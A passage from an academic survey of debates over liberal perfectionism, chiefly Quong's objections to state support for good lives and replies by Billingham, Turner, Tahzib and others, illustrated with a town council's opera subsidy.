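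Billingham adds that perfectionists could make similar claims for museums, parks and sporting excellence. He also argues, more ambitiously, that a wide range of good options is itself a public good. Suppose a town's opera house, jazz club and folk club each sell 600 tickets a month and need to sell 500 to stay open. An arena opens, and the regulars at all three start going there one evening in four. Sales at each of the older venues fall to 450, and all three close. Every regular went to the arena only on nights when she preferred it, and none could have saved her old venue by going there one more evening. Yet all of them may be worse off than before. The council could prevent this by subsidising each venue for the missing 50 sales, without having to think that anyone had made a mistake.

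The loss can also persist, because once the venues have gone, no single resident has an incentive to change what she buys to bring them back. Billingham concludes that good lives may be more like justice than Quong believes, since people who run their own lives well may still need a state to coordinate them.

In principle this is a good answer to Quong, but how many actual subsidies it defends against his objection depends on what they pay for and how large they are. It works fairly well for several items on Quong's list. A park improves the street for people who never go in, a historic building does the same for anyone who walks past, and a gallery preserves paintings for people not yet born, who cannot buy tickets now.

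The subsidised opera seat is harder to justify. Suppose each newcomer's visit to the opera gives the rest of the town £5 worth of benefit, perhaps from busier streets and fuller restaurants. That would justify taking about £5 off the price, but a council that cuts a £60 seat to £20 has taken off £40. It needs another reason for the remaining £35, and Quong will suspect that the council believes people undervalue opera. The argument from the range of options doesn't justify the rest of the discount, because it supports keeping enough good venues open but doesn't specify which ones.

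Quong could also question whether such policies are perfectionist. If residents already want solidarity or a choice of venues, the council can simply appeal to what they want. If they don't, and the council provides these things because they ought to want them, it is judging them negatively after all. But residents may want something because they rightly think it worth having, and the council may fund it because it is worth having. That is a perfectionist reason, and it implies no criticism of anyone's choices. The council can use it only where it and the residents already agree about what is good, which is roughly where Chan's moderate perfectionism was meant to apply.

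### Whether an accurate judgment can wrong anyone

Many subsidies remain paternalistic on Quong's definition. Suppose a council surveys its residents and finds that 300 of them meant to go to the opera last year but only 40 did. It cuts ticket prices for a week each spring to encourage the other 260 to go. The council's belief that these residents need encouragement to carry out their plans is unflattering, but the evidence supports it. Turner reports that several philosophers, including Nicolas Cornell and David Enoch, have asked how acting on a justified belief could be wrong merely because of what the belief is about.

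Cornell argues that a person's motive may reflect badly on her character without making her action impermissible. A man who visits his aunt in the hope of an inheritance may show poor character, but he does nothing wrong by visiting. Turner sees a further difficulty, which Enoch has examined in detail. If the council wrongs the 260 by believing what its survey shows, then people must sometimes have moral reasons not to believe what their evidence supports. Many philosophers find that implausible, and defending it would require substantial argument in the theory of knowledge.

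Peter de Marneffe had already argued in 2006 that mistakes in practical judgment are normal, so thinking that someone is wrong about what is best for him in a particular decision "does not imply that he is stupid". David Birks later criticised Quong's claim that the paternalist treats an adult as if he lacked, at least temporarily, the ability to pursue his own good, and Turner agrees with Birks. A man who never gets round to booking a seat makes poor use of this ability but has not lost it, even temporarily.

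Begon, in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, describes a way to restate the objection without requiring anyone to ignore evidence about other people's judgment. On this view, people may distrust one another's judgment, and may be right to, but acting on that distrust is wrong because another person's autonomy gives us an "exclusionary reason", a reason to disregard certain considerations when we decide what to do. A husband may know from long experience that his wife regrets ordering the fish. What she eats is still up to her, so he should not tell the waiter to bring her the lamb, even if she would enjoy it more.

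This version explains very well what is wrong with ordering for someone else, but it is less convincing against a subsidy. If the husband offers to pay for dinner provided she has the lamb, he is acting on the same distrust, and she may find him tiresome, but she still decides what to eat. A critic could insist that he must not act on his distrust in any way. That would rule out even suggesting the lamb because he expects her to choose badly.

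The difficulty is general, because much ordinary kindness fits Quong's definition. A woman offers to go running with a friend because she expects the friend to stay in bed otherwise, and a mother posts a winter coat to her adult son, who can afford one but won't buy it. Volberg (2015), in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing*, argued that if paternalism is prima facie wrong and we have a duty to reduce wrongness in the world, Quong's account makes impossible demands on us. Quong could deny that we have so broad a duty. He could also say that the wrong in such cases is slight and the kindness easily outweighs it. But if these acts need so little justification, state subsidies for opera tickets may not need much more.

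### Moral status and social status

Quong answers the question about justified beliefs by saying that the council's judgment matters because of what it implies about citizens' moral status. Turner denies that it implies anything about that status. He says Quong's argument works only if everyone agrees that we should not deny people's equal moral status, and if judging someone's willpower or rationality to be poor always denies it. He thinks it will be hard to find an account of equal status that meets both conditions. If equal status meant an equal ability to make prudent choices, the council would be denying it, but nobody believes that people are equal in that respect. If it means that everyone deserves the same moral consideration whatever their abilities, everybody accepts it, but a council can still give full consideration to a man who never books his tickets.

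Perhaps equal status requires the council to treat residents as if they all chose equally well, even though they don't. Turner replies that a paternalist could then say "so much the worse for equal moral status", since she has no reason to accept a duty to engage in an obvious fiction. Quong could reply that liberal states do seem to maintain fictions of this kind. An election officer gives equal weight to the votes of someone who has read every manifesto and someone who has read none. But the same state may remind every voter of the date because it knows that some would otherwise not vote, and hardly anyone thinks this demeans the electorate. So the state can treat voters as equals and still make allowances for their failings.

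Rawls's own theory also seems to favour Turner, since it requires only a minimum degree of the moral powers. If a low opinion of a resident's willpower reduced his status, a lower opinion would presumably reduce it further. His status would then vary with his abilities, which Rawls and his followers want to avoid.

Quong describes citizens as free as well as equal, so Turner considers whether paternalism denies their freedom rather than their equality. Gerald Dworkin held that being recognised as a creature capable of making choices has intrinsic value. Turner answers that nobody is perfectly rational, so recognising someone as capable of choice always means recognising an imperfect capacity. That recognition is consistent with thinking that the person sometimes chooses badly.

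Turner thinks paternalism can damage social status, which depends on how other people regard us and how we regard ourselves as a result. He suspects that this was Quong's real concern. Quong challenged his critics to say that paternalistic policies are "no threat at all" to citizens' moral status, but nobody can threaten a status that people have simply because they are persons. Stigma is a real threat to social status, because people may look down on neighbours who seem to need help that others can do without. Quong also wants to weigh the harm of paternalism against a policy's benefits, such as an evening at the opera, and this makes better sense if the harm is to social status than if it is an insult to moral status.

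Turner expects paternalistic policies to do more damage where class and wealth already divide people, so the case against paternalism depends on the society. In a more equal society, citizens may find it easier to see such a policy as a guard against lapses that everyone is prone to. If people do despise those a policy helps, the state has as much reason to try to change that attitude as to drop the policy.

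If social status is what matters, a non-coercive perfectionist policy could be more insulting than a coercive one. A seat belt law uses force but stigmatises hardly anyone, because drivers of every class forget their belts. A campaign to get more people to *Fidelio* uses no force, but in a town where a taste for opera is a mark of class, it may stigmatise the residents who lack that taste.

### Why the state is not a peer

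Quong had also argued that paternalists usually set themselves above the people they help. Turner points out that a person can make this comparison in two ways. She may think she can decide better than you what is good for you, which raises familiar doubts about her expertise and her right to interfere. Or she may think she is better at running her own life than you are at running yours. Quong's charge concerns the second thought, which Turner argues a state cannot have.

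Turner uses "state" to mean the abstract body that outlasts governments and belongs to the United Nations. It has no personal life to manage well or badly. "The state doesn't drink Coke or wear seatbelts," he writes. He sees no reason for citizens to mind being told that the state carries out its projects better than they carry out theirs. Such comparisons hurt when they come from someone who could be our social equal, which the state could not be. Few people, for example, feel humiliated because their bank keeps better accounts than they do.

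Ministers, councillors and civil servants are people, so they can make the hurtful comparison, but they don't have to. A councillor can vote for a tax on sugary drinks with her own habits in mind. If she thinks she is immune to ordinary people's weaknesses, Turner regards that as her own failing, not as part of paternalism.

He also rejects Quong's complaint that the state shows disrespect by treating everyone alike. The complaint came up in an exchange with Steven Wall, who imagined a friend offering a man $50 to visit a natural park, and the state subsidising the visit, each to get him to appreciate natural beauty. Wall thought that if the friend does not violate the man's autonomy, neither does the state. Quong replied that the friend's offer is easier to justify because she knows the man.

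Turner answers with a story about two letters. In the first, a stranger explains that people in general fail to appreciate nature, so she is posting free park tickets through random letterboxes. The recipient thinks she is eccentric and gives the ticket away. In the second, the writer says that she knows the recipient and has noticed his own failure to appreciate nature, and she includes enough detail to prove it. The second writer considers his individual case, as Quong recommends, but her letter is much more offensive.

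If so, a friend's interference is acceptable for some reason other than detailed knowledge. Turner thinks the reason is the friendship itself, because friends try to understand how we see ourselves and intervene carefully. Even then, it can be painful to discover that a friend, of all people, thinks we need managing. He considers the $50 insensitive for that reason and says an offer of dinner would be better.

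A general subsidy avoids this problem. The legislature believes that some citizens neglect the park, but it does not know which ones or how many, so Turner doubts that it has judged anyone in particular. A discount for everyone also conceals who needed it, whereas a scheme that picked out weak-willed residents would expose them to their neighbours. Turner connects this with what the philosopher Ian Carter calls "opacity respect", a refusal to look behind how people present themselves in public and grade their abilities. Carter links the idea to political liberalism. Turner thinks a state may assess how well its citizens choose, but does better not to examine them individually.

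Quong compared undiscriminating paternalism to imprisoning every member of a racial group because one unknown member has committed a crime. Turner replies that imprisonment violates the rights of the innocent, and that singling out a racial group stigmatises its members and continues a history of injustice. A park subsidy does none of these things. Quong has since acknowledged to Turner that "stop and frisk" searches would have been a better example. Such searches are milder than prison, but targeting one racial group would still stigmatise its members.

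Some subsidies lack the advantage of generality. Turner discusses a scheme that pays city people to visit rural parks and country people to visit city museums, and he admits it could reinforce each group's stereotypes of the other. A council that advertised its cheap opera seats only in the streets around the wrestling hall would run the same risk. He also accepts that the benefits of distance disappear in small communities, where it is harder to separate the state from the individuals who govern. A citizen may take a national tax for granted, but in a town of 10,000 he may know which councillor proposed the opera scheme and her opinion of wrestling.

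Turner has no doubt that many officials, even in a large state, hold the public in contempt. He thinks that citizens who suspect this may reasonably resent a policy that would otherwise wrong nobody. He therefore wants governments to show that they regard citizens as equals, while staying impersonal enough that nobody feels singled out. This is hard to do, because politicians who visibly share the public's weaknesses may avoid seeming contemptuous but be accused of hypocrisy.

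Turner gives good reasons to reject the claim that paternalism denies citizens' equal status regardless of the paternalist's attitude. His argument gives less assurance that opera subsidies are respectful than that seat-belt laws are, because contempt for other people's tastes is common among people who care about art. A scornful councillor and a modest one may vote for the same subsidized tickets. On Turner's view, residents have reason to resent the scornful councillor, but that councillor's scorn gives them no complaint against the modest one and may not be a reason to abolish the tickets.

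### Paternalism that protects autonomy

Chris Mills argued in 2013 that Quong's explanation of what is wrong with paternalism relies on a particular kind of liberalism. As Billingham presents the argument, Quong treats respect for the two moral powers as an idea that liberals in general share, but it comes from Rawls. A liberal who starts from autonomy will say that we should respect people's capacity to direct their own lives. She will object to paternalism that damages this capacity, but she has no reason to object to paternalism that protects it. If a state subsidises addiction clinics because it expects many addicts to put off treatment if they have to pay the full price, the subsidy is paternalistic on Quong's definition, but on an autonomy-based view it need not wrong the addicts.

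Quong had already objected that concern for autonomy would permit some paternalism, and that people such as his monk could reasonably reject the ideal of autonomy. Mills points out that both objections depend on Quong's wider theory. The first succeeds only if we assume that all paternalism is presumptively wrong. An autonomy-based liberal can say that some of it isn't, and count permitting it as a merit of her view. The second succeeds only if an account of respect has to be acceptable to every reasonable citizen, which political liberals believe but Raz does not. Mills's reply weakens Quong's claim to have found a fault in perfectionism that any liberal should recognise.

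Sládeček also defends the argument from autonomy against Quong, on the ground that it permits only weak interventions within a strictly limited scope. He adds that Mill's older argument, that each person is the best judge of his own good, can still hold if we apply it only to particular situations in which a person's own judgment should be decisive. Perfectionists may not welcome this second defence, because how to spend a free evening looks like such a situation. Mill's argument could then count against the opera scheme, though Quong himself had given up that objection.

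Mills's argument also does not protect every perfectionist policy. Clinics and adult literacy classes plausibly help people to direct their own lives. But a cheaper seat at *Fidelio* adds little to the autonomy of a resident who already has plenty of good ways to spend an evening, unless the subsidy keeps the range of options from becoming too narrow. Billingham also notes that some liberals who value autonomy strictly oppose paternalism. They may hold that others must respect the choices of anyone who meets a low threshold of rationality, even choices that undermine that person's own autonomy.

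In a 2022 book, Collis Tahzib went further and denied that paternalism in Quong's sense is objectionable. His earlier thesis had argued that the state has a duty to promote good lives, and he used this duty to answer several objections to perfectionism, including Kramer's complaint that a state bent on improving its citizens behaves like a village busybody. Such a duty would also help against the charge of paternalism. When a physiotherapist phones a patient because she expects him to skip his exercises, she is doing her job, though the same call from a neighbour might be intrusive. If helping people to live well were the state's job, the state would have to consider where they are likely to go wrong. Quong denies that the state has this job, and his argument concerns the state's authority over its citizens.

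## Whether such support is legitimate, 2011 to 2022

Quong's third objection is that promoting good lives is not the state's job. Quong thinks the council may lack the legitimacy to impose an opera subsidy even if the subsidy manipulates nobody and does not assume that anyone lacks willpower.

Quong builds on a distinction that the American philosopher A. John Simmons drew between doing good and having a right to obedience. A gardener who tidies a stranger's lawn may do it beautifully, but the owner doesn't owe her a fee. Cerovac (2014), in *An Overview of Liberalism without Perfection*, explains that on Quong's view liberal perfectionists miss this distinction, because they think a state is legitimate because it helps its citizens flourish. Cerovac adds that Quong does not discuss a possible way out, David Estlund's idea of normative consent. On this idea, authority can bind people who never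 agreed to it if it would have been wrong of them to refuse. This would help the council only if residents would be wrong to refuse to pay for the opera, so perfectionists would still have to show that residents owe the money.

### Raz, the aunt and the doctor

Raz's theory of authority seems to favour the council. His "normal justification thesis" starts from the reasons a person already has. Someone else normally has authority over him if he would act on those reasons better by treating her directives as binding than by deciding for himself. A hiker lost in fog has good reason to get down safely. If he is more likely to do so by obeying a guide than by trusting his own sense of direction, the guide has authority over his route.

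Quong told Marshall that he finds this idea appealing, and gave an example. Several people lie badly injured after an accident, and the paramedics will not arrive for a while. A doctor among the bystanders starts telling the others what to do. Within limits, the other bystanders have a duty to obey her, because that is the best way for each of them to help the victims.

In Quong's other case, a man spends his evenings watching re-runs of a sitcom, though he has most reason to learn chess. His aunt can see this, and he would make better decisions of this kind if he did as she told him. The thesis seems to give her authority over his evenings, but he plainly has no duty to take up chess because she says so. Quong's explanation is that the man's reasons for learning chess concern only his own good, so he doesn't owe it to his aunt or anyone else to learn.

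Raz anticipated this difficulty and replied that people often have reason to make personal decisions for themselves, so a man who obeys his aunt usually fails to act on all his reasons. Quong answers that deciding correctly sometimes matters more than deciding for oneself, and that even then the aunt gains no authority. This seems right. If the man were ruining his health by refusing to see a dentist, her advice would become more urgent, but she would still have no authority over him.

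Quong therefore limits the thesis to duties of justice. The state can have authority over citizens when obeying it helps them do what justice already requires. It can therefore have the authority to tax them to help the poor, but it seems to lack the authority to tax them to fund opera, however much good opera does.

Much then depends on what counts as a duty of justice. Quong says the bystanders have such a duty to the accident victims, but many philosophers would call it a duty of beneficence. If justice requires rescuing strangers, a perfectionist can ask why it does not also require giving them something worthwhile to do with their lives.

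The argument also concerns authority, which some kinds of support don't require. The aunt cannot order her nephew to learn chess or take £20 from his wallet to buy him a chess set, but she may give him one. Similarly, the council claims authority over residents when it taxes them for the opera, but not when it spends the proceeds of a voluntary lottery or when the mayor praises the singers. Quong holds that every exercise of political power needs public justification, including those that Rawls exempted. But he told Marshall that he holds this partly because he thinks the state's function is to secure just conditions, which perfectionists deny.

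### Whether citizens owe one another good options

One response is to reject Quong's account of authority. In a footnote, Billingham reports that Joseph Chan defended an alternative view of legitimacy in "Political Authority and Perfectionism" (2012) and that Quong replied in the same issue of *Philosophy and Public Issues*, but does not set out either side's argument. Anyone who rejects Quong's account needs another on which the council may tax residents for the opera but the aunt may not run her nephew's evenings. It may not be enough that the council answers to voters and the aunt doesn't, since it is doubtful that a town vote requiring everyone to learn chess would give anyone a duty to learn it.

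Billingham accepts Quong's account and argues that Raz can satisfy it. Raz thinks citizens already owe one another the conditions of an autonomous life, including an adequate range of good options. He allows the government to act on this only if its laws "merely reflect and make concrete" duties that citizens have anyway. On this view, a tax that keeps that range adequate is like the doctor's orders, because it helps people do what they already ought to do.

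In his book Quong calls this the most plausible reply open to a perfectionist. He answers that once everyone has a fair share of resources, people will have enough good options without the state's help, and that any argument otherwise will turn out to be paternalistic. Billingham objects that this only repeats the second objection, the charge of paternalism. Quong had said the argument about legitimacy would succeed even if perfectionists could answer that charge, but he now needs the charge to defend the argument.

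Billingham is right about this. Whether fair shares would produce enough good options depends on how markets and cultures work. If they would, the council has nothing to do under Raz's duty. If they would not, for example because a new arena draws customers from three smaller venues and all three close, the duty is unfulfilled and the council has authority to act under Quong's own test. That authority would rarely extend to saving the opera house in particular.

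Perfectionists can also offer their own theory of what justice entitles people to. Quong thinks such theories face a problem about responsibility. Suppose two residents receive equal shares, and one spends hers on books and music while the other spends his on scratch cards. If the state gives him more because his life is going badly, she has to pay for his choices. If it holds him responsible for them, he ends up with what a neutralist would have given him, so the perfectionist theory adds nothing to the neutralist one.

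Billingham offers Ben Colburn's theory as a counterexample. Colburn thinks justice requires equal access to autonomy, so some people may end up less autonomous than others if they are responsible for it. But on his view, nobody can be responsible for how her life goes without a background of decent opportunities, including "a broad and equal range of opportunities for different ways of life". The state must therefore provide that background first, and may have to reduce inequalities of wealth that put some opportunities beyond poorer people's reach. This theory holds people responsible for their choices but still requires more than fair shares of money. However, Colburn would not let the state rank ways of life, so his theory could justify supporting opera as part of a broad range, but not because opera is good.

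Collis Tahzib goes further in *A Perfectionist Theory of Justice* (2022) and makes promoting good lives a principle of justice. According to Mang's *Perfectionism, Public Reason, and Excellences*, Tahzib takes three principles from Rawls, which require equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity and allow only inequalities that most benefit the worst-off. He adds a fourth, the principle of perfection, which requires the state to establish and maintain social conditions that help people to flourish. If this is a principle of justice, then by Quong's own test the council has authority to tax for the opera.

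Tahzib gives liberty and opportunity strict priority over perfection. This worries Mang because no actual society has fully achieved fair equality of opportunity, and more money could always be spent on it. A council with £100,000 for the opera could nearly always spend it on tutors in its poorest schools instead, so the opera might never be funded. Mang suggests that Tahzib could drop the strict priority or argue that many excellences also serve justice. For instance, a person who is open-minded and fair in private life is more likely to be so as a voter, so a state that cares about justice has reason to cultivate those virtues. This is a good argument for schooling that cultivates them, but a weaker one for subsidising opera tickets.

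### Disagreement about justice

Quong can reply that the state may not act on Tahzib's fourth principle, because reasonable people reject it. But reasonable people also reject the third. Libertarians and socialists disagree about taxation at least as deeply as opera lovers and wrestling fans disagree about how to spend an evening. Quong then has to explain why the state may act on a disputed view of justice but not on a disputed view of the good, a challenge philosophers call the asymmetry objection.

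Fowler and Stemplowska (2014), in *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again*, examine Quong's answer. Quong admits that reasonable people disagree about questions of justice, such as abortion. He also argues that people sometimes agree more about the good than about justice, since hardly anyone disputes that heavy drinking is bad for the drinker. His answer depends on the kind of disagreement, not the amount.

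In a justificatory disagreement, people share premises for judging the dispute but draw different conclusions from them. Quong's example is an argument between Tony and Sara about whether the government may force the Catholic Church to ordain women. Tony thinks equal hiring rules should not apply to associations of this kind, and that forcing the Church would sacrifice too much religious freedom. Sara thinks equality of opportunity matters more. Each accepts that the other is appealing to a genuine political value.

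In a foundational disagreement, people share no such premises. Sara also argues with Mike about recreational drugs. Mike appeals to the word of God. Sara is an atheist who thinks morality concerns only how people treat one another, so she believes drug use cannot be wrong if it harms nobody else. Neither can offer anything the other would recognise as a reason.

Fowler and Stemplowska summarise Quong's argument in steps, which in simplified form are these:

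1. Reasonable people disagree about justice as well as about the good life.
2. The state may act legitimately when a disagreement is justificatory, but not when it is foundational.
3. Reasonable disagreements about justice are always justificatory.
4. Reasonable disagreements about the good life are almost always foundational.
5. So the state may act on disputed views about justice, but it is unlikely that it may act on disputed views about the good life.

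Step 2 also gives Quong an answer to Chan, who had argued that people can accept a fair vote on the opera just as they accept one on roads. Quong thinks a fair vote is not enough. If Sara loses to Tony, the state can cite a value she holds, religious freedom, as well as the vote count. If the state can cite only a vote, Quong thinks its policy is "procedural or majoritarian" and not distinctively liberal.

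Step 4 looks doubtful for the opera. Two residents may agree that music, spectacle and company are good for people, and disagree only about whether opera or wrestling offers more of them for the money. They seem to be in the same position as Tony and Sara. A resident who thinks all entertainment distracts people from God is closer to Mike. The same subsidy can therefore provoke both kinds of disagreement.

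Fowler and Stemplowska mainly attack the idea that justificatory disagreement makes coercion acceptable. They ask how much the two sides must share for a disagreement to count as justificatory. Suppose Alice thinks privacy at work is an important value and Rob thinks it isn't a value at all, although both believe in freedom, equality and fair cooperation. If those shared beliefs are enough, then Alice's side may impose a privacy law on Rob if it wins a vote. Quong could tell Sara that the law in her case rested on a value she held, but nobody can tell Rob that. They can tell him only that he shares the basic values and that the vote was fair, and the council could tell a resident who lost a vote on the opera the same thing.

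Quong could instead require each side to accept every value the other relies on. Rob could then object to the privacy law as strongly as to a religious one. But many ordinary disputes about justice would become foundational, and Quong would have to say either that the state may not act on them or that one side is unreasonable.

He might try to avoid this choice by requiring citizens to give all the relevant political values a plausible weight. Fowler and Stemplowska reply that people can care as much about the weight of a value as about its existence. Most people on both sides of the abortion debate see some value in a woman's control over her body and some in the life of the foetus. They disagree about which matters more, and for many of them their view on this is fundamental. If the state may impose a weighting on people who deeply reject it, it is unclear why it may not also impose a value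 on them.

The appeal to plausibility also helps perfectionists. Chan can use it to argue that no plausible weighting of values favours the life of the drug addict in his example. Quong could object that people reach this conclusion for different reasons, a utilitarian because addicts suffer and a Muslim because the Quran forbids drugs. But political liberals also expect people to accept liberalism's basic ideas for different reasons. A utilitarian may value fair cooperation because it increases welfare, and a believer because God commands it. Fowler and Stemplowska add that the judgment about the addict may not depend on any deeper theory, since many Kantians would give up Kant's ethics if it turned out to recommend daily drug use as the best way to live.

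Another possible defence is that disputes about justice are attempts to interpret the same basic ideals. Fowler and Stemplowska answer with the example of American constitutional law, where judges share a text and agree on much of what it requires. A strict originalist, who reads the text as literally as possible, still gives no weight to a colleague's argument about its best moral reading, because he thinks moral ideas are as irrelevant to the task as they would be to reading a hardware manual. So people can interpret the same document without sharing a standard for judging their interpretations.

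This example shows that agreement at the most general level may give the losing side very little reason to accept the outcome. A wrestling fan who accepts that "aesthetic experience is good for people" has at least as much reason to accept the opera as the originalist has to accept a ruling based on moral philosophy. The example doesn't show that the two kinds of disagreement are the same, since the originalist and his colleague agree that the constitution binds them both, whereas Mike and Sara don't agree that God's word binds anyone.

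### The citizens who must accept the reasons

Quong's further answer depends on who the reasonable citizens are. He prefers an internal conception of political liberalism, on which the state must justify its laws only to the imaginary citizens of a well-ordered liberal society. On this conception, pluralism is a result of liberalism itself, since people with secure freedoms will always come to disagree about how to live. He contrasts this with an external conception, on which the reasonable citizens are the actual residents of the town, or at least the sensible ones. He calls it external because it treats pluralism as a fact about the world that liberalism has to accommodate.

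According to Billingham, these citizens all regard one another as free and equal, and society as a fair system of cooperation. They accept that the burdens of judgment lead reasonable people to different views of life, and they think laws therefore need reasons that all reasonable citizens can accept. Each also holds a liberal conception of justice and gives it priority over his other beliefs. They may otherwise believe anything about the good.

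Disagreements between such people about justice are justificatory by definition, because anyone who lacked the shared premises would not be one of them. The definition does not guarantee any shared premises about the good, so disagreements about it need not be justificatory. On Quong's view, even if the council surveyed all 10,000 residents and found that they all thought music was good for people, this would not help, because we can still imagine a reasonable citizen who thinks otherwise.

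Quong gave Marshall several reasons for ignoring the survey. Real people sometimes hold repugnant views, and a theory that required their agreement would make justice depend on prejudice. Anyone who leaves out the bigots is already idealising the public, so it is better to idealise openly. The internal conception also keeps justice from changing with public opinion. Finally, he doubts that anyone can justify liberalism to people who reject its most basic ideas, just as nobody can answer "why be moral?" without assuming some moral notions.

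These are good reasons against using a survey to override the equality of citizens, but weaker reasons for disregarding a survey that finds agreement about music. If every resident accepts the council's reason for funding the opera, it is hard to say which of them the council disrespects by acting on it, since only a hypothetical resident would have a complaint.

Andrew Lister, a Canadian political theorist, pointed out how much of Quong's argument depends on his definition of a reasonable citizen. Billingham quotes Lister's remark that Quong's asymmetry is "a matter of construction rather than a discovery". In *Public reason and perfectionism* (2014), Lister also argued that the two halves of Quong's project are separable. A person can oppose all paternalism while denying that political decisions need reasons everyone can accept, or insist on such reasons and still accept some perfectionism,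 if there are claims about the good that nobody can reasonably reject. "Friendship is good for people" looks like such a claim in the ordinary sense of "reasonably", and Quong can exclude it only by pointing out that his definition doesn't mention friendship.

Critics from the other side complained that Quong's public was too small. Gerald Gaus called the view sectarian because, under it, laws bind everyone but need to be justified only to people who already accept a demanding form of liberalism. In Billingham's account, the dispute was about citizens who care about freedom and equality but weigh them against their religious and other beliefs. Gaus would include these citizens in the public, but Quong would exclude them because they might veto essential liberal laws, such as a ban on employment discrimination. Quong accepted that this made his view sectarian in a sense, but only towards people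 who really are unreasonable. He later told Marshall that such people keep the same package of rights as everyone else, although they have no protected right to act in order to deny others equal standing.

Kevin Vallier, who shares Gaus's approach, argued that a theory should exclude as few people as it can. Quong sees no value in a larger public for its own sake, and thinks the only question is whether it is the right one. His position is consistent, but it means he cannot object to a rival theory merely because it excludes more people.

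### A public that values autonomy or excellence

Billingham uses this opening to construct a perfectionist version of the internal conception. It too starts from imaginary citizens who regard one another as free and equal and want to justify laws to one another. But it also defines them as valuing autonomy and accepting duties to promote it, or as accepting general claims such as "art contributes to the good life of most people". These citizens share premises when they disagree about arts funding, so their disputes are justificatory, and the state may act on the result of a fair vote. The council's subsidy is then publicly justified, although the argument for it is the same as before.

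Quong admitted that he had "no very well developed objection" to this proposal, but wondered what its point was. Someone who thinks she knows that art is good could simply say so, without appealing to imaginary citizens. Billingham answered that a perfectionist can believe that a few claims about the good cannot reasonably be rejected but many others can, and can want to respect people who disagree about those others. The proposal also shows that Quong's claim to justify laws to all reasonable citizens is no better than the perfectionist's.

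Billingham argues that Quong's public does not rest on ideas that all liberals share, though Quong might say it does. All liberals believe in freedom, equality and fairness, but many utilitarians and perfectionists deny that these values require public justification in Rawls's sense. Raz is one of them, so Quong's definition seems to exclude from the public one of the best-known liberal philosophers of his time. Some of Quong's political values are also not fundamental to liberalism. Public safety is not a distinctively liberal idea, but it counts because everyone can accept it and because it protects free and equal citizens. Billingham thinks much the same is true of the value of art, which contributes to those citizens' well-being and gives them more to choose from.

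Tahzib defined the public more definitely in a 2019 article, "Perfectionism: Political, Not Metaphysical", and developed the idea in his book. On his account, a reasonable citizen accepts freedom, equality and fairness, and also the value of moral, intellectual and artistic excellence. Christian and Confucian ideals remain open to reasonable disagreement, so the state may not act on them even if they are true. But someone who denies that artistic excellence has any value counts as unreasonable, so his objection to a subsidised gallery carries no more weight than a racist's objection to equal rights does on Quong's view.

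Tahzib's thesis of the same year, which contains an essay with the same title, explains why a perfectionist should want public justification. Tahzib grounds it in civic friendship, in which citizens care about one another and act together on shared values. Most perfectionists already think friendship helps make a life good, so they have their own reason to value civic friendship. Billingham had argued that citizens can be civic friends without public justification if they debate honestly and accept democratic procedures. Tahzib replies with the example of two flatmates, Eve and Fred, who have nothing in common except a rule that they take turns choosing what to do together at weekends. Eve drags Fred to church one week, he drags her to the ballet the next, and each is bored by the other's choice. The rule is fair and both accept it, but they are hardly friends.

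This also counts against Chan's suggestion that a wrestling fan may accept the opera this year because he can hope for a sports hall next year. Tahzib thinks something is missing if that is all the residents share. But he allows exceptions to public justification, because civic friendship is one good among others and a sufficiently valuable policy could outweigh it. He expects few exceptions, since much art will pass the test and private donors will support some of the rest. The council would usually weigh civic friendship only against the extra value of something like fumage, the surrealist technique of painting with smoke.

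Mang thinks Tahzib's definition of reasonable citizens risks making his argument circular. If reasonable citizens value artistic excellence by definition, then a proof that they can all accept a gallery will convince only people who already value artistic excellence. Tahzib foresaw this complaint, and he argues separately that we should think of society as "a fair striving for human flourishing between free and equal persons", an idea from which he derives his definition. Mang finds this argument illuminating but asks what the definition adds to it. Tahzib himself calls the definition "strictly speaking dispensable" and defends it as a way of making the reasoning more vivid.

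Mang thinks it has the opposite effect, because Tahzib needs the word "reasonable" in two senses. Tahzib says that the state may not promote Christianity because people reasonably disagree about it. This is persuasive if the word has its ordinary meaning, roughly that sensible and decent people reject Christianity. But his claim that no reasonable person rejects artistic excellence relies on his own definition. If he used that definition throughout, his case against a Christian state would become much weaker, because a Christian could also define "reasonable" so that no reasonable person rejects Christianity.

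The definition also fits badly with civic friendship. The wrestling fan who sees no value in art lives in the town and pays his share of the tax. If the council justifies its support for art to an imaginary citizen who loves excellence instead of to him, it has not found common ground with him. Quong can avoid this difficulty because he does not base public justification on friendship between actual people.

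Tahzib fairly objects in return that Chan, and Mang in his earlier work, never explained whom they meant when they said that reasonable people accept certain judgments about the good. If they meant actual people, they would need a vast survey to prove the claim, and the survey would probably find some exceptions. Mang concedes that moderate perfectionists have been unclear about this, and he no longer claims that all reasonable people agree.

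### What could decide between the two publics

Quong's public and the perfectionist public reach opposite verdicts on the same subsidy, so a neutralist needs a reason to prefer Quong's. Quong has suggested that justice requires public reasons between free and equal people who disagree, because such people need a shared basis for settling fundamental political questions. Billingham answers that this doesn't establish what the shared basis should contain. A perfectionist can agree that citizens need one and say that it includes the importance of autonomy.

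A neutralist could try to fill the gap by asking what people must agree on to live together. They need common rules about violence and property, but not a common view of opera, because those who like it can go and the others can stay at home. This is the most promising reason for keeping beliefs about art out of the definition. But as Fowler and Stemplowska point out about a similar argument, a society doesn't need a single compulsory scheme for health care or education either, and liberals such as Quong think that justice may require the state to provide both. A test of necessity would therefore exclude much of what these liberals want the state to do, along with support for opera.

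We would not usually call a man unreasonable because he finds no value in art, though we might think he was missing something. We would say something harsher about a man who denied that his neighbours were his equals. So the ordinary use of "unreasonable" favours Quong's public over Tahzib's. But it also favours a larger public than Quong's, one that includes Raz and the believer who sometimes weighs her faith against political values.

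The two sides disagree about what a state is for, and each assumes its own answer when it describes the citizens whose agreement it seeks. Quong thinks the state exists to secure just conditions, and his citizens share only what that task requires, while Tahzib's also share the aim of helping people flourish, which he thinks is part of the state's purpose. Billingham doubts that Quong has given an independent argument for preferring one group of citizens to the other, though he does not rule one out. Tahzib's argument for his group starts from a picture of society that a neutralist need not accept. Until someone finds a better argument, neither the council nor the wrestling fan can refute the other by appealing to such citizens, because whether they would all welcome the opera depends on which aims they are assumed to share.

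## Whether official approval insults citizens, 2011 to 2022

Suppose the mayor gives a speech calling opera one of the best things in the town. The speech costs residents nothing and doesn't change ticket prices, and she believes that residents run their own lives well. She has not manipulated anyone by Nozick's test or acted paternalistically by Quong's definition, and she has imposed no duty that would require authority. If she has still wronged a wrestling fan, it must be because of what her speech implies about his place in the town.

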